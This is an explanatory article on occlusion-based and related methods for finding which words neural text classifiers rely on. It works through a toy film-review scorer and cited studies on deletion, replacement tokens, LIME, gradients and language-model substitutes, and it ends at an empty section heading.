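# Occlusion and activation maximisation: finding the words a text classifier relies on

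## Text classifiers and what it means to rely on a word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news by topic, flag abusive comments or decide whether a film review is favourable. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical settings (weights) that training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

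A trained network outputs a label, usually with a probability, but people often need to know which words led to that label. A website that removes a post may have to give its author a reason, and a developer may suspect that good test results depend on something irrelevant, such as a name in an email header. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, adds a legal reason, citing Recital 71 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lists an explanation among the safeguards for people subject to automated decisions.

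Occlusion and activation maximisation are two ways to look for the words a text classifier relies on. Occlusion removes a word from a document and measures the change in the classifier's score. Activation maximisation searches for the inputs that raise a score the most. Both require some understanding of how the classifier turns a sentence into a score.

### From a sentence to a label

The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, per vocabulary entry. This vector is the token's embedding. In the standard version of BERT, a widely used language model, the table has 30,522 entries and each embedding has 768 numbers (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*). Training tends to give similar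 embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "film" and "movie".

The embeddings pass through layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum a, often max(0, a), which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. Without the nonlinear function, the network would compute a single weighted sum, and a word would add the same amount to the score regardless of the words around it.

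The last hidden layer yields a vector h that represents the whole document. From h the classifier computes one number per class, the class score or logit:

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a vector of weights for class k and b_k a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

With two classes, the prediction depends only on z, the score of the first class minus the score of the second. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where p is the probability of the first class, and the classifier chooses that class whenever z is above zero.

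### An example classifier

One small classifier will serve as the test case from here on. It labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its score for "positive" is

z = −1 + 3 × max(excellent, superb) + 2 × good − 3 × (not AND good) + 2.5 × "8/10"

Each word counts as 1 if the review contains it and 0 if it does not. All other words count as 0. The review "excellent film" has a score of z = −1 + 3 = 2, so the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

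The constant −1 makes "negative" the default, with p = 0.27 for a review that contains none of the listed words. A review that contains "excellent", "superb" or both gains 3. "Good" adds 2, but a review with both "not" and "good" loses 3, so "not good" scores −2, which gives p = 0.12. The rating "8/10" acts as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. If the task is to judge what the prose conveys, a rating at the bottom of the page lets the classifier get the label right without judging the prose.

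The formula can be written as a neural network. A hidden neuron that computes max(0, not + good − 1) has activation 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, and another such neuron over "excellent" and "superb" can subtract the surplus when the two occur together. The example is artificial because anyone can read the formula and check a method's answer against it. Nobody can write down a real classifier's behaviour in one line, so a method's wrong answer may go unnoticed.

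The example also shows why analysts often work with the score instead of the probability. Adding "8/10" contributes 2.5 to z in both cases, but it raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.82 for "film" and only from 0.88 to 0.99 for "excellent film". The later evidence looks weak because the sigmoid flattens out at its ends. With more than two classes, the probability of one class can also rise because the scores of the others fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If "positive" has score 2 and two rival classes have score 1 each, the probability of "positive" is 0.58. If both rivals drop to −1, it rises to 0.91, even though the score for "positive" is still 2.

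### Reliance as a counterfactual claim

A classifier relies on a word if removing or changing that word would change the output, as measured by a stated comparison. This claim is counterfactual because it concerns a document other than the one at hand. Counterfactual claims about people are hard to check, but Harbecke notes that one can check them directly for a classifier by editing the text and running the program again.

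A claim about how much a classifier relies on a word must state what the word is compared with. In the "excellent film" example, z = 2. Compared with plain "film", the word "excellent" raises z by 3 and decides the label. Compared with "good film", where z = 1, it raises z by only 1 and the label stays positive. Neither figure is the true importance of "excellent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. It explains that every such method needs a reference to measure against, whether stated or implicit, and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. It also warns against confusing an attribution with a causal effect. Deleting a word is an intervention on the program's input, so its effect on the output is causal in a plain sense, but it shows nothing about what the reviewer would have written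 had she liked the film less.

Correlation is perhaps the easiest thing to mistake for reliance. Suppose that reviews containing "masterpiece" are nearly always positive and usually contain "excellent" too. Their average score will be high, but "masterpiece" has a weight of 0 in the formula, so deleting it never changes the score.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, produced the same situation with real data. They trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then divided the credit for the predictions using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. In one version, revealing a feature didn't change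 the expected values of the others, and body mass index received no credit. In the other, revealing a feature also updated the expected values of the features correlated with it, and body mass index received credit even though the model had never used it.

Chen and colleagues found the correlational version useful for some purposes. In a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, it recovered more of the true genes. It suited that task because the aim was to learn about the biology, and the model was only a tool for doing so. For rejected loan applicants, the version that ignores correlations was better. When they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, the predicted risk of default fell much faster under that version's ranking. Measuring reliance, as defined above, is like the loan case, so it calls for the version that ignores correlations.

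A word that a person would cite may also play no part in the decision. Any reader would name "riveting" as the reason why "riveting film" is a favourable review; the example classifier gives it −1 and calls it negative. The converse happens as well. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe a collection of newsgroup posts in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts to an electronics group. A classifier trained on this collection probably learns the name as a sign of electronics, and one explanation method did highlight it in a post that the classifier had to sort. The human annotator who marked the relevant words in the same post passed over it. (The "probably" is theirs, and it is right to keep it: a highlight from one method is weaker evidence than a rerun without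 the name.)

A classifier may respond to a word in other contexts but not in the document at hand, or it may respond there in the opposite direction. For example, if a classifier adds 2 to a review's score for the word "good" and subtracts 3 for the pair "not good", then "good" raises the score of "good film" by 2 but lowers the score of "not good" by 1. A list of words to which the classifier generally responds therefore doesn't show what any of them did in a particular review.

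### Local and global explanations

That last confusion comes from mixing up two kinds of explanation. A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one document. For example, this review was classified as positive because it contains "excellent". A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves across many documents, such as that mentions of "8/10" push reviews towards "positive". The example classifier's formula is a complete global explanation, and one can derive every local explanation from it. With real classifiers, people have only partial explanations, and they need an argument to get from one kind to the other. A hundred local explanations based on "excellent" support a global claim only as far as those documents resemble the rest. Conversely, a global tendency may not hold for the document that somebody has complained about.

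### Faithfulness and plausibility

The example classifier labels the review "riveting, 8/10" positive, with z = 1.5. An explanation that highlights "riveting" would satisfy most readers but be false, while the correct explanation, which highlights "8/10", may look like a malfunction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for these two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge would see no reason to doubt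 it.

On their view, human judgement therefore cannot test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand it and would not need the explanation. Harbecke raises a related objection to using words chosen by experts as the standard, because a correct explanation of a wrong prediction may point to words that no expert would choose.

An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would still be worthless as an account of what the model had done. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats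 utility, the help that an explanation gives with a concrete task, as separate from the other two qualities. This separation has some empirical support. When Sun compared several forms of highlighting, the form that did best on most measures still showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one of the usual tests of faithfulness.

How to measure faithfulness is less settled. Nobody can observe a large network's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes. Sun notes that deleting a word may produce an unusual text, remove useful context along with the word, or test only one kind of dependence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations should not be required to be strictly faithful. An explanation is an approximation and necessarily loses information, so a determined critic will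 always find a counterexample. Even for the example classifier, a list with one number per word must lose something, because the −3 belongs to "not" and "good" together. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs.

### Two methods from image recognition

Occlusion measures how much one document's score would change if a given word were not there. Activation maximisation starts from the classifier instead and finds the inputs that give a class score or a hidden neuron its highest value. Both methods came to text from work on images.

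Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or merely used the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The idea predates their paper. Harbecke credits Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) with explaining a classifier's prediction by how much it changes when a feature is removed. For text, Poerner and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2016), who replaced words with a neutral stand-in, and Kádár and colleagues (2017), who left them out.

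Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the name "activation maximisation" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They studied hidden neurons in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, reasoning that the pattern a neuron responds to most strongly gives a first idea of what it does. One can look for that pattern among existing images or construct it by adjusting pixels step by step. Simonyan and colleagues used the second method to maximise class scores in a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class they tried, they obtained an artificial image showing the class as the network had learned it. As late as 2023, Baeumel and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts to use activation maximisation on language. Text is harder to adjust step by step because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small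 amount, such as from "good" slightly towards "excellent".

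## Occlusion: removing a word and measuring the change

Occlusion runs the same classifier on two texts, one complete and one without a chosen word, and subtracts the second score from the first. If x is the full text, x∖i the text without its i-th word and s_c the score of class c, the occlusion effect of word i is

r_c(i) = s_c(x) − s_c(x∖i)

A positive effect means the word raised the score of the class, and a negative effect means it lowered it. An effect of zero means the score is the same without the word.

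### The procedure

An analyst who wants to explain one prediction proceeds as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the score of the chosen class.
2. Remove one word, leaving either a gap or a replacement, and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one. The difference is the word's occlusion effect.
4. Put the word back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other word.

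The example classifier gives the review "not good film 8/10" a score of z = 0.5, which makes it narrowly positive. Four more runs yield the effects:

| Text | z | Missing word | Occlusion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good film 8/10 | 0.5 | none | |
| good film 8/10 | 3.5 | not | −3 |
| not film 8/10 | 1.5 | good | −1 |
| not good 8/10 | 0.5 | film | 0 |
| not good film | −2 | 8/10 | 2.5 |

Only the rating keeps this review positive. The effects are separate measurements, and they need not add up to the score.

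A text of n words takes n + 1 runs, so a review of 120 words takes 121. No run depends on another's result, so a computer can process them in parallel. Long documents still take a lot of computation, because they need more runs and each run takes longer.

To display the result, a program colours each word by the sign of its effect and makes the colour stronger as the effect grows. In the example, "8/10" would be bright blue, "not" bright red, "good" pale red and "film" white. If the program scales the colours to the largest effect in each text, a review whose largest effect is 0.1 will look as vivid as one whose largest effect is 3, so the display should include the scale.

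Rajwadi, Glackin and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification*, produced such displays for a network they had trained on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. The word "absolutely" counted as positive in "I like this movie, absolutely brilliant" and as negative in "I hate this movie, absolutely trash". They also found that the network had learned to use ratings in the text, such as "2 out of 10" in a negative review and "11 stars" in a positive one. A review in this collection is labelled negative if the reviewer gave the film 4 points or fewer, and positive if they gave it 7 or more. A rating in the text therefore reveals the label, as "8/10" does in the example classifier.

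### Score or probability

Because the sigmoid flattens out at its ends, removing a word can change the class score a lot but the probability very little. The example classifier gives "excellent good 8/10 film" a score of 6.5. Removing "8/10" lowers the score by 2.5, but the probability falls by only 0.0165, from 0.9985 to 0.9820. Removing "excellent" from "excellent film" lowers the score by 3 and the probability by 0.61. The drops in score are similar, but the second drop in probability is 37 times the first. The probability of the first review is saturated, meaning it is too close to 1 to change much when any one word is removed.

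Rajwadi and colleagues worked with probabilities, and one of their sentences shows the same thing in a trained network. The network gave "What an AMAZING!!! movie, brilliant and outstanding" a probability of 0.991. The probability fell to 0.956 without "amazing", to 0.958 without "brilliant" and to 0.968 without "outstanding". The largest drop, 0.035, understates how much "amazing" mattered. The network computes its probability with a sigmoid, so the score is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which falls from about 4.7 to 3.1 without "amazing". The same fall of 1.6 would take an undecided review from a probability of 0.5 to 0.17.

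Saturation distorts comparisons between documents more than comparisons within one. With two classes, a lower score always means a lower probability, so both measures rank the words of a single text in the same order. The change in probability is also useful when someone whose post was removed asks whether the decision depended on one word. A tiny change is then the right result, because the classifier would have made the same decision without that word.

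### Which class, and how much text

The analyst must also choose a class. The predicted class is suited to explaining the classifier's decision, and the true class to finding the cause of an error. With two classes and the score z, switching classes only reverses the sign of each change.

With more classes, a word can affect one class score without affecting the decision. Suppose that removing "win" from a news article lowers the scores for sport, politics and business by 1 each. The effect on the sport score is 1, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so all three probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the effect on the runner-up class from the effect on the predicted class avoids this problem, as does measuring the change in probabilities instead of scores. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the removal, so a word's effects on all the classes add up to zero.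 Harbecke argues that every explanation method should have this property, since otherwise a word could count in favour of both "positive" and "negative".

Another choice is how much text to remove at a time. A classifier that reads word pieces may split "8/10" into "8", "/" and "10". If only the "8" is removed, the classifier may still recognise a rating from "/10", so measuring the effect of the whole word requires removing all its pieces together. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) removes either single words or whole clauses, depending on how fine-grained an explanation is wanted. Cleaning the text beforehand also limits what occlusion can measure. Rajwadi and colleagues strip capitals and punctuation before their network reads a review, so "AMAZING!!!" becomes "amazing" and the exclamation marks can't contribute to the prediction.

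When a word occurs more than once, removing one occurrence can leave the score unchanged even if the classifier relies on the word. The example classifier checks only whether "good" is present, so it gives "good acting, good film" a score of 1 and still gives 1 after either "good" is removed. Each occurrence therefore has an effect of 0. Removing both measures the effect of the word rather than of a single mention, and it lowers the score by 2, to −1. Highlighted text normally shows the effect of each occurrence separately, so a reader could easily conclude that the classifier ignores "good".

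### Representation erasure

The method Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 applies to any feature of an input, not only to words. Robnik-Šikonja's *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* describes a software package that implements the method. He calls the method fast but warns that it may miss information that the model holds redundantly. The package also offers a slower method, which samples from all subsets of the features.

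Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the idea to neural networks for text. They erased words, single numbers in the word embeddings and hidden neurons, and measured each time how much worse the network predicted the correct label. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability of that label, the importance of a word is

I = average of (L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word

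where the average runs over the test examples that contain the word. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms of the subtraction the other way round, but its tables follow the order given here.) Importance has no upper limit and can't fall below −1, the value for a word whose removal makes the correct label certain.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to three networks that read a sentence word by word and sort it into five classes from very negative to very positive. The simplest, a standard recurrent network, carries a single vector forward from word to word. An LSTM adds gates that control what the vector keeps, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions. The networks' accuracies were 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6%. The importance of "excellent" rose in the same order, from 1.9 to 4.9 to 6.8, and "masterpiece" reached 104 in the bidirectional LSTM. They concluded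 that the LSTMs are more sensitive to words that express sentiment, presumably because of the gates.

The relative measure makes this comparison hard to interpret. When a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, L is close to zero, so even a small increase is large relative to L. Removing "8/10" from "excellent good 8/10 film" hardly changes the probability, yet "8/10" has an importance of 11.1. Removing "excellent" from "excellent film" reverses the decision, but "excellent" has an importance of only 9.3. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore arise because the LSTMs give higher probabilities to the labels they get right. The same problem affects the ranking of words within one network.

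Words with negative importance are easier to interpret, because erasing them improved the network's prediction. In the bidirectional LSTM, "skip" scored −0.83 in the favourable sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "bonehead" −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and "best" −0.80 in an ironic sentence about the best way to hope for any enjoyment. A value of −0.8 means that erasing the word reduced L by 80%, which would raise the probability of the correct label from, for example, 0.1 to 0.63. Li and colleagues sorted these errors into patterns, including sentiment words that describe the plot, irony, and concessions such as "flat, but with a revelatory performance". This may be the most useful result in the paper, because developers can use it to identify the kinds of sentence the network gets wrong.

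They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. A review of 120 words has about 10³⁶ possible subsets, far too many to try, so they trained a second network to decide whether to keep or remove each word. If the label changes, the network receives a reward of 1 divided by the number of words removed, so removing one word gives a reward of 1 and removing four gives 0.25. A further term favours making the same choice for neighbouring words. On hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, location and value, the network had to remove more words to change the label from a bidirectional LSTM than from a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences. With the LSTM, it also sometimes removed passages about the wrong aspect of the hotel.

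Li and colleagues based this comparison on sample reviews, and the search doesn't guarantee the smallest set. The passages about the wrong aspect may not be a fault of the method, because the LSTM may actually have relied on them. It predicted the five-point rating for rooms correctly only 29.8% of the time, against 39.4% for the memory network.

Li and colleagues' experiments on embeddings show that a network can rely heavily on something it doesn't need. In networks that used GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made word embeddings, erasing one of the 50 numbers in each embedding hurt performance far more than erasing any other on almost every task. That number correlated with word frequency. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, another number linked to frequency became dominant. When they removed both, accuracy after retraining did not drop. Erasure correctly identified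 what the first network used, but the remaining numbers held enough information for a retrained network to perform as well. Similarly, a large occlusion effect shows that a trained classifier relies on a word, but not whether a classifier trained without that word would do worse.

### Comparing hidden vectors or whole distributions

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed words in the same way but compared the vectors that represent the sentence inside the network. If h(S) is the vector for the full sentence and h(S∖i) the vector without word i, the omission score is

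omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S∖i))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The main network in the study reads a picture's caption and predicts features of the picture. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", "baby" and "bed" had the highest scores. The photograph that best matched the network's prediction showed a baby on a bed with a laptop. When "baby" was removed from the caption, the best match was a photograph of a man lying on a bed.

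Omission scores also depend on the sentence around a word. In the article's 2016 preprint, a statistical model given only the removed word explained 48% of the variation in scores for the picture task. Several nouns scored high as the subject of a caption but low as the second item in a pair, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby".

The preprint suggests applying the omission score to text classifiers by taking h from the layer before softmax. The score is then less informative about the label than an occlusion effect is. Suppose the class score is the first number in h. If removing a word changes h from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the omission score is 0.29 although the class score is still 1. If h changes from (2, 0) to (1, 0), the class score halves, but the omission score is 0 because the direction of h hasn't changed. The omission score also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish words that support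 a label from words that oppose it.

März, Asgari and colleagues (2022), in *XPASC*, compare outputs, but for all classes at once. They studied classifiers trained on labels that simple rules, such as keyword lists, had assigned automatically, and wanted to know whether the classifiers relied too much on those keywords. For each word they compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities P for the full text and Q for the text without the word:

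D(P‖Q) = P_1 × ln(P_1 / Q_1) + … + P_K × ln(P_K / Q_K)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It suits a classifier with many classes when no single class is of special interest, but it too has no sign. It has no upper limit, although März and colleagues give its range as zero to one. With two classes, a fall in one class's probability from 0.99 to 0.10 gives a divergence of 2.2. The divergence also saturates because it works on probabilities. It is 0.013 for removing "8/10" from "excellent good 8/10 film" and 0.83 for removing "excellent" from "excellent film".

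### Gradients and LIME

Gradient saliency also scores every word, but without removing any words. It computes how fast the output would change if the word's embedding changed by an infinitesimal amount. Multiplying that rate by the full change in the embedding estimates the effect of removing the word. The estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of the input. Li and colleagues considered linearity too strong an assumption, although two of them had used gradients in earlier work.

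The example classifier shows how far off the estimate can be. If the input for "excellent" in "excellent film" varies smoothly from 1 (present) to 0 (removed), the probability initially changes at a rate of 3 × p × (1 − p) = 0.31, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.31. The actual fall is 0.61, because the sigmoid gets steeper as the input decreases. Harbecke objects to varying the input smoothly, because only certain points in the embedding space correspond to words. The gradient therefore describes the network's response to inputs that it will never receive. He accepts that behaviour near a word can sometimes indicate behaviour further away, but thinks that one has to check this for each network. Gradients do take little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the network cover every word, however long the text.

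Jourdan and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Fel and colleagues in which occlusion was more faithful than several gradient methods on both LSTMs and BERT. Such results depend on the test used to measure faithfulness. Harbecke points out that researchers use occlusion both to produce explanations and to evaluate them, and a test that deletes words will tend to favour a method that ranks words by deleting them.

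LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, deletes many words at a time, chosen at random. It runs the classifier on many of these shortened texts and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to texts that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If words contribute independently to the score, as in "excellent good 8/10 film", the coefficients match the occlusion effects. They differ for "not good", where the scores are −2 for the full text, 1 for "good", −1 for "not" and −1 for the empty text. A linear model that weights all four equally gives "good" a coefficient of +0.5, but its occlusion effect is −1. The coefficient averages the effect of "good" with and without "not", whereas occlusion measures it only with "not" present. The more strongly LIME's weighting favours the original, the closer its coefficient for "good"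 gets to −1. Shapley values also average over many deletions, but weight them differently. Occlusion avoids this sampling, which Jourdan and colleagues give as one reason for choosing it.

LIME and occlusion need only the classifier's outputs, whereas gradients require access to the weights and the omission score requires a hidden vector. Occlusion works on a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial service with undisclosed workings, as long as one can submit edited texts and read the results. Its precision depends on what the service returns. Unrounded probabilities let one recover the differences between class scores, but if removing a word changes a probability from 0.9985 to 0.9982 and the service rounds both to 1.00, the effect disappears. If the service returns only a label, occlusion can show which single words change the label when removed, but it can't measure the effect of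 the others.

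## What to put in place of the removed word

Occlusion compares a classifier's scores for a text with and without a word. Only the score with the word is well defined, because the classifier needs a complete input and removing a word leaves a gap. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, therefore treat the score without the word as something one can only approximate, by choosing what to put in the gap.

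The choice of replacement can change a word's measured effect a lot. For example, "not good film" has a score of −2. If "good" is removed and nothing takes its place, its effect is −1. If "excellent" replaces it, the score rises to 2, so the effect is −4.

### The available replacements

Deleting a word moves every later word forward by one position. Most of the alternatives put a special token in the word's place. A vocabulary usually has an unknown-word token for words it doesn't cover and a padding token that brings short texts up to a common length. BERT and similar models also have a mask token. During pretraining, BERT learns to guess words hidden behind mask tokens. It is then trained on labelled texts to make a classifier (fine-tuning), normally without mask tokens.

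"Replacing a word with zero" can mean two things. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean substituting the padding token, which is entry zero in BERT's vocabulary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses it to mean substituting an all-zero embedding, which need not belong to any token.

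Hase and colleagues also introduced attention masking. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each token's vector takes in a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. Attention masking sets the removed token's weight to zero and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. Unlike deletion, this keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions, as the supplement to their paper explains. It requires access to the network's attention weights, which commercial services rarely give.

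The last option is to fill the gap with ordinary words that a language model considers likely there.

| Replacement | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The other words and their order | Length, positions and often grammar |
| Unknown-word token | Length and positions | The text contains a token that is rare in training |
| Padding token | Length and positions | Filler appears in the middle of the text |
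| Mask token | Length and positions | The text contains a token that fine-tuning left out |
| Zero vector | Length and positions | The network receives an embedding that may match no token |
| Attention masking | Positions of the other words | The other tokens share the removed token's weight |
| Words from a language model | Usually length and grammar | The text gains new content |

### The out-of-distribution objection

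An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the texts on which the classifier trained. The objection to occlusion runs as follows:

1. Removing a word often produces an out-of-distribution input.
2. Training corrects the classifier's outputs only on training texts. On other kinds of text, the output may depend on accidents such as the random weights with which training began.
3. The occlusion effect subtracts an output of this second kind from an ordinary one.
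4. The effect therefore combines the loss of the word with the classifier's reaction to a strange text.

Harbecke and Alt illustrate this with a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Suppose it gives "It's a masterpiece" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and any ungrammatical text 0.05. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", and deleting "a" leaves "It's masterpiece". Both are ungrammatical, so both words have an effect of 0.90, although only "masterpiece" expresses an opinion. Suppose the classifier also gives "It's a failure" 0.05. Deleting any word leaves the probability at 0.05, so every word, including "failure", has an effect of zero. The effects show how the classifier responds to ungrammatical text rather than how it responds to sentiment.

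In an example from Kim and colleagues, a trained network gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with the padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, a drop of about 1.75 in the score z. When they replaced it with the word "a" instead, the probability was 0.977. They conclude that the padding token, not the loss of the comma, caused most of the fall.

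The seriousness of the problem depends on the first premise, which is often weak for single deletions. Both groups tested their methods on SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is drawn from film reviews. Its training set contains phrases as well as full sentences. The average training text has about 11 words and the average validation text 23, according to the supplement by Hase and colleagues. A classifier trained on these data has processed many fragments, so "It's a" may not be very different from its training texts. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that deleting a single word reduced a classifier's accuracy only slightly. An average can hide large errors on particular words, but this one suggests that most single deletions don't disrupt the classifier's predictions.

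### Averaging over likely substitutes

Harbecke and Alt's remedy is to replace the word with many plausible alternatives and average the results. They call the method OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. If f_c(x) is the probability of class c for the full text, the effect of word i is

r_c(i) = f_c(x) − Σ_v p(v | x∖i) × f_c(x with v in place of word i)

The sum runs over the possible substitutes v, and p(v | x∖i) is the probability that a language model assigns to v given the rest of the text. In practice, Harbecke and Alt draw 100 substitutes from BERT for each word. Harbecke says the aim is to remove a word's information while keeping the sentence's structure.

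The calculation is easy to follow with the example classifier, using scores instead of probabilities. Suppose a language model suggests four words for the gap in "___ film":

| Substitute | Likelihood | z |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | 1 |
| excellent | 0.2 | 2 |
| great | 0.2 | −1 |
| short | 0.2 | −1 |

The average score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. "Excellent film" scores 2, so "excellent" has an effect of 1.6, compared with 3 under deletion. The effect is smaller because many likely substitutes are also favourable. Harbecke and Alt also compute the standard deviation of the outputs, which is 1.2 here. It measures how much the choice of word matters at that position. It doesn't depend on the word actually there, so it would be the same for "boring film".

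One test of OLM used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment. The classifier correctly labelled the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. OLM gave "forced" a large effect, whereas deletion and the unknown-word token did not, because some of OLM's substitutes reversed the prediction. Replacing "forced" with "warm" lowered the probability of "negative" to 0.0007, and replacing it with "beautiful" lowered it to 0.00014. These results are compatible, since the classifier doesn't need "forced" to call the review negative, but a favourable word in that position would have changed its decision.

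Substitutes can also make a negative word count as evidence for a positive review. The classifier gave "good film, but very glum" a probability of 0.98 of being positive. Harbecke reports that "bad" came up in 26 of the 100 draws for "glum", and that this substitution lowered the probability to 0.003. Those draws alone contribute about 0.25 to the effect of "glum", so OLM counts the word as evidence for a positive review. This is correct as a comparison with what reviewers tend to write after "but very", but readers could misinterpret it as showing that the classifier treats "glum" as praise.

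Harbecke and Alt computed the correlation between the methods' effects within each text and averaged it for each of three datasets. OLM's correlation with deletion was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Harbecke gives the corresponding figures for deletion and the unknown-word token as 0.73, 0.64 and 0.35. The choice between these two simple methods therefore matters too, but the correlations don't show which method is more faithful.

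The figures for grammaticality are low because a language model tends to produce words that make a sentence grammatical, so it repairs faulty sentences and leaves good ones intact. For "The person confessed responsible", it produced "was" in place of "confessed", and the classifier then labelled the sentence grammatical. Harbecke compared 165 ungrammatical sentences with 678 grammatical ones, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. The average effect per word was 0.275 in the ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in the grammatical ones. When a task includes faulty text, likely substitutes don't represent the full range of texts the classifier has to label.

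A substitute must also fit the single gap left by the removed word. If a verb requires a particular preposition, leaving the preposition in place limits which verbs the language model can produce. The method also can't use natural alternatives that have more or fewer words.

### Input marginalisation

Kim and colleagues developed nearly the same method independently and called it input marginalisation, after the operation in probability theory that averages over an unknown quantity. They also average the probabilities over likely substitutes, but then compare log-odds:

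effect = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the probability for the full text and q is the average probability over the substitutes. With two classes, the log-odds are the score z in different units, so the measure largely avoids saturation.

Computing the average over BERT's whole vocabulary is slow. Kim and colleagues kept only the substitutes with a likelihood above 0.00001, about 791 per word on average, and their results correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. A sentence of 20 words still requires nearly 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for deletion.

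Marginalisation was compared with the padding and unknown-word tokens on SST-2. One test measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability as the highest-scoring words were replaced one after another. A smaller area means that the probability fell faster, which suggests that the ranking had found words that mattered. Across 700 sentences, the average area was 0.497 for marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. Marginalisation also gave smaller effects to words that human annotators had marked as neutral, 0.053 on average compared with 0.175 for padding. This second result is evidence more of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on a word that people consider neutral.

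The explanation also depends on the language model that supplies the substitutes. In one comparison, "film" had an effect of 0.256 and "movie" an effect of 0.631. After Kim and colleagues trained the language model further on film reviews, the effects fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. They regard the later figures as more reasonable. Anyone using the method should therefore report which language model they used, since a different one may change the ranking.

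### Words that the context gives away

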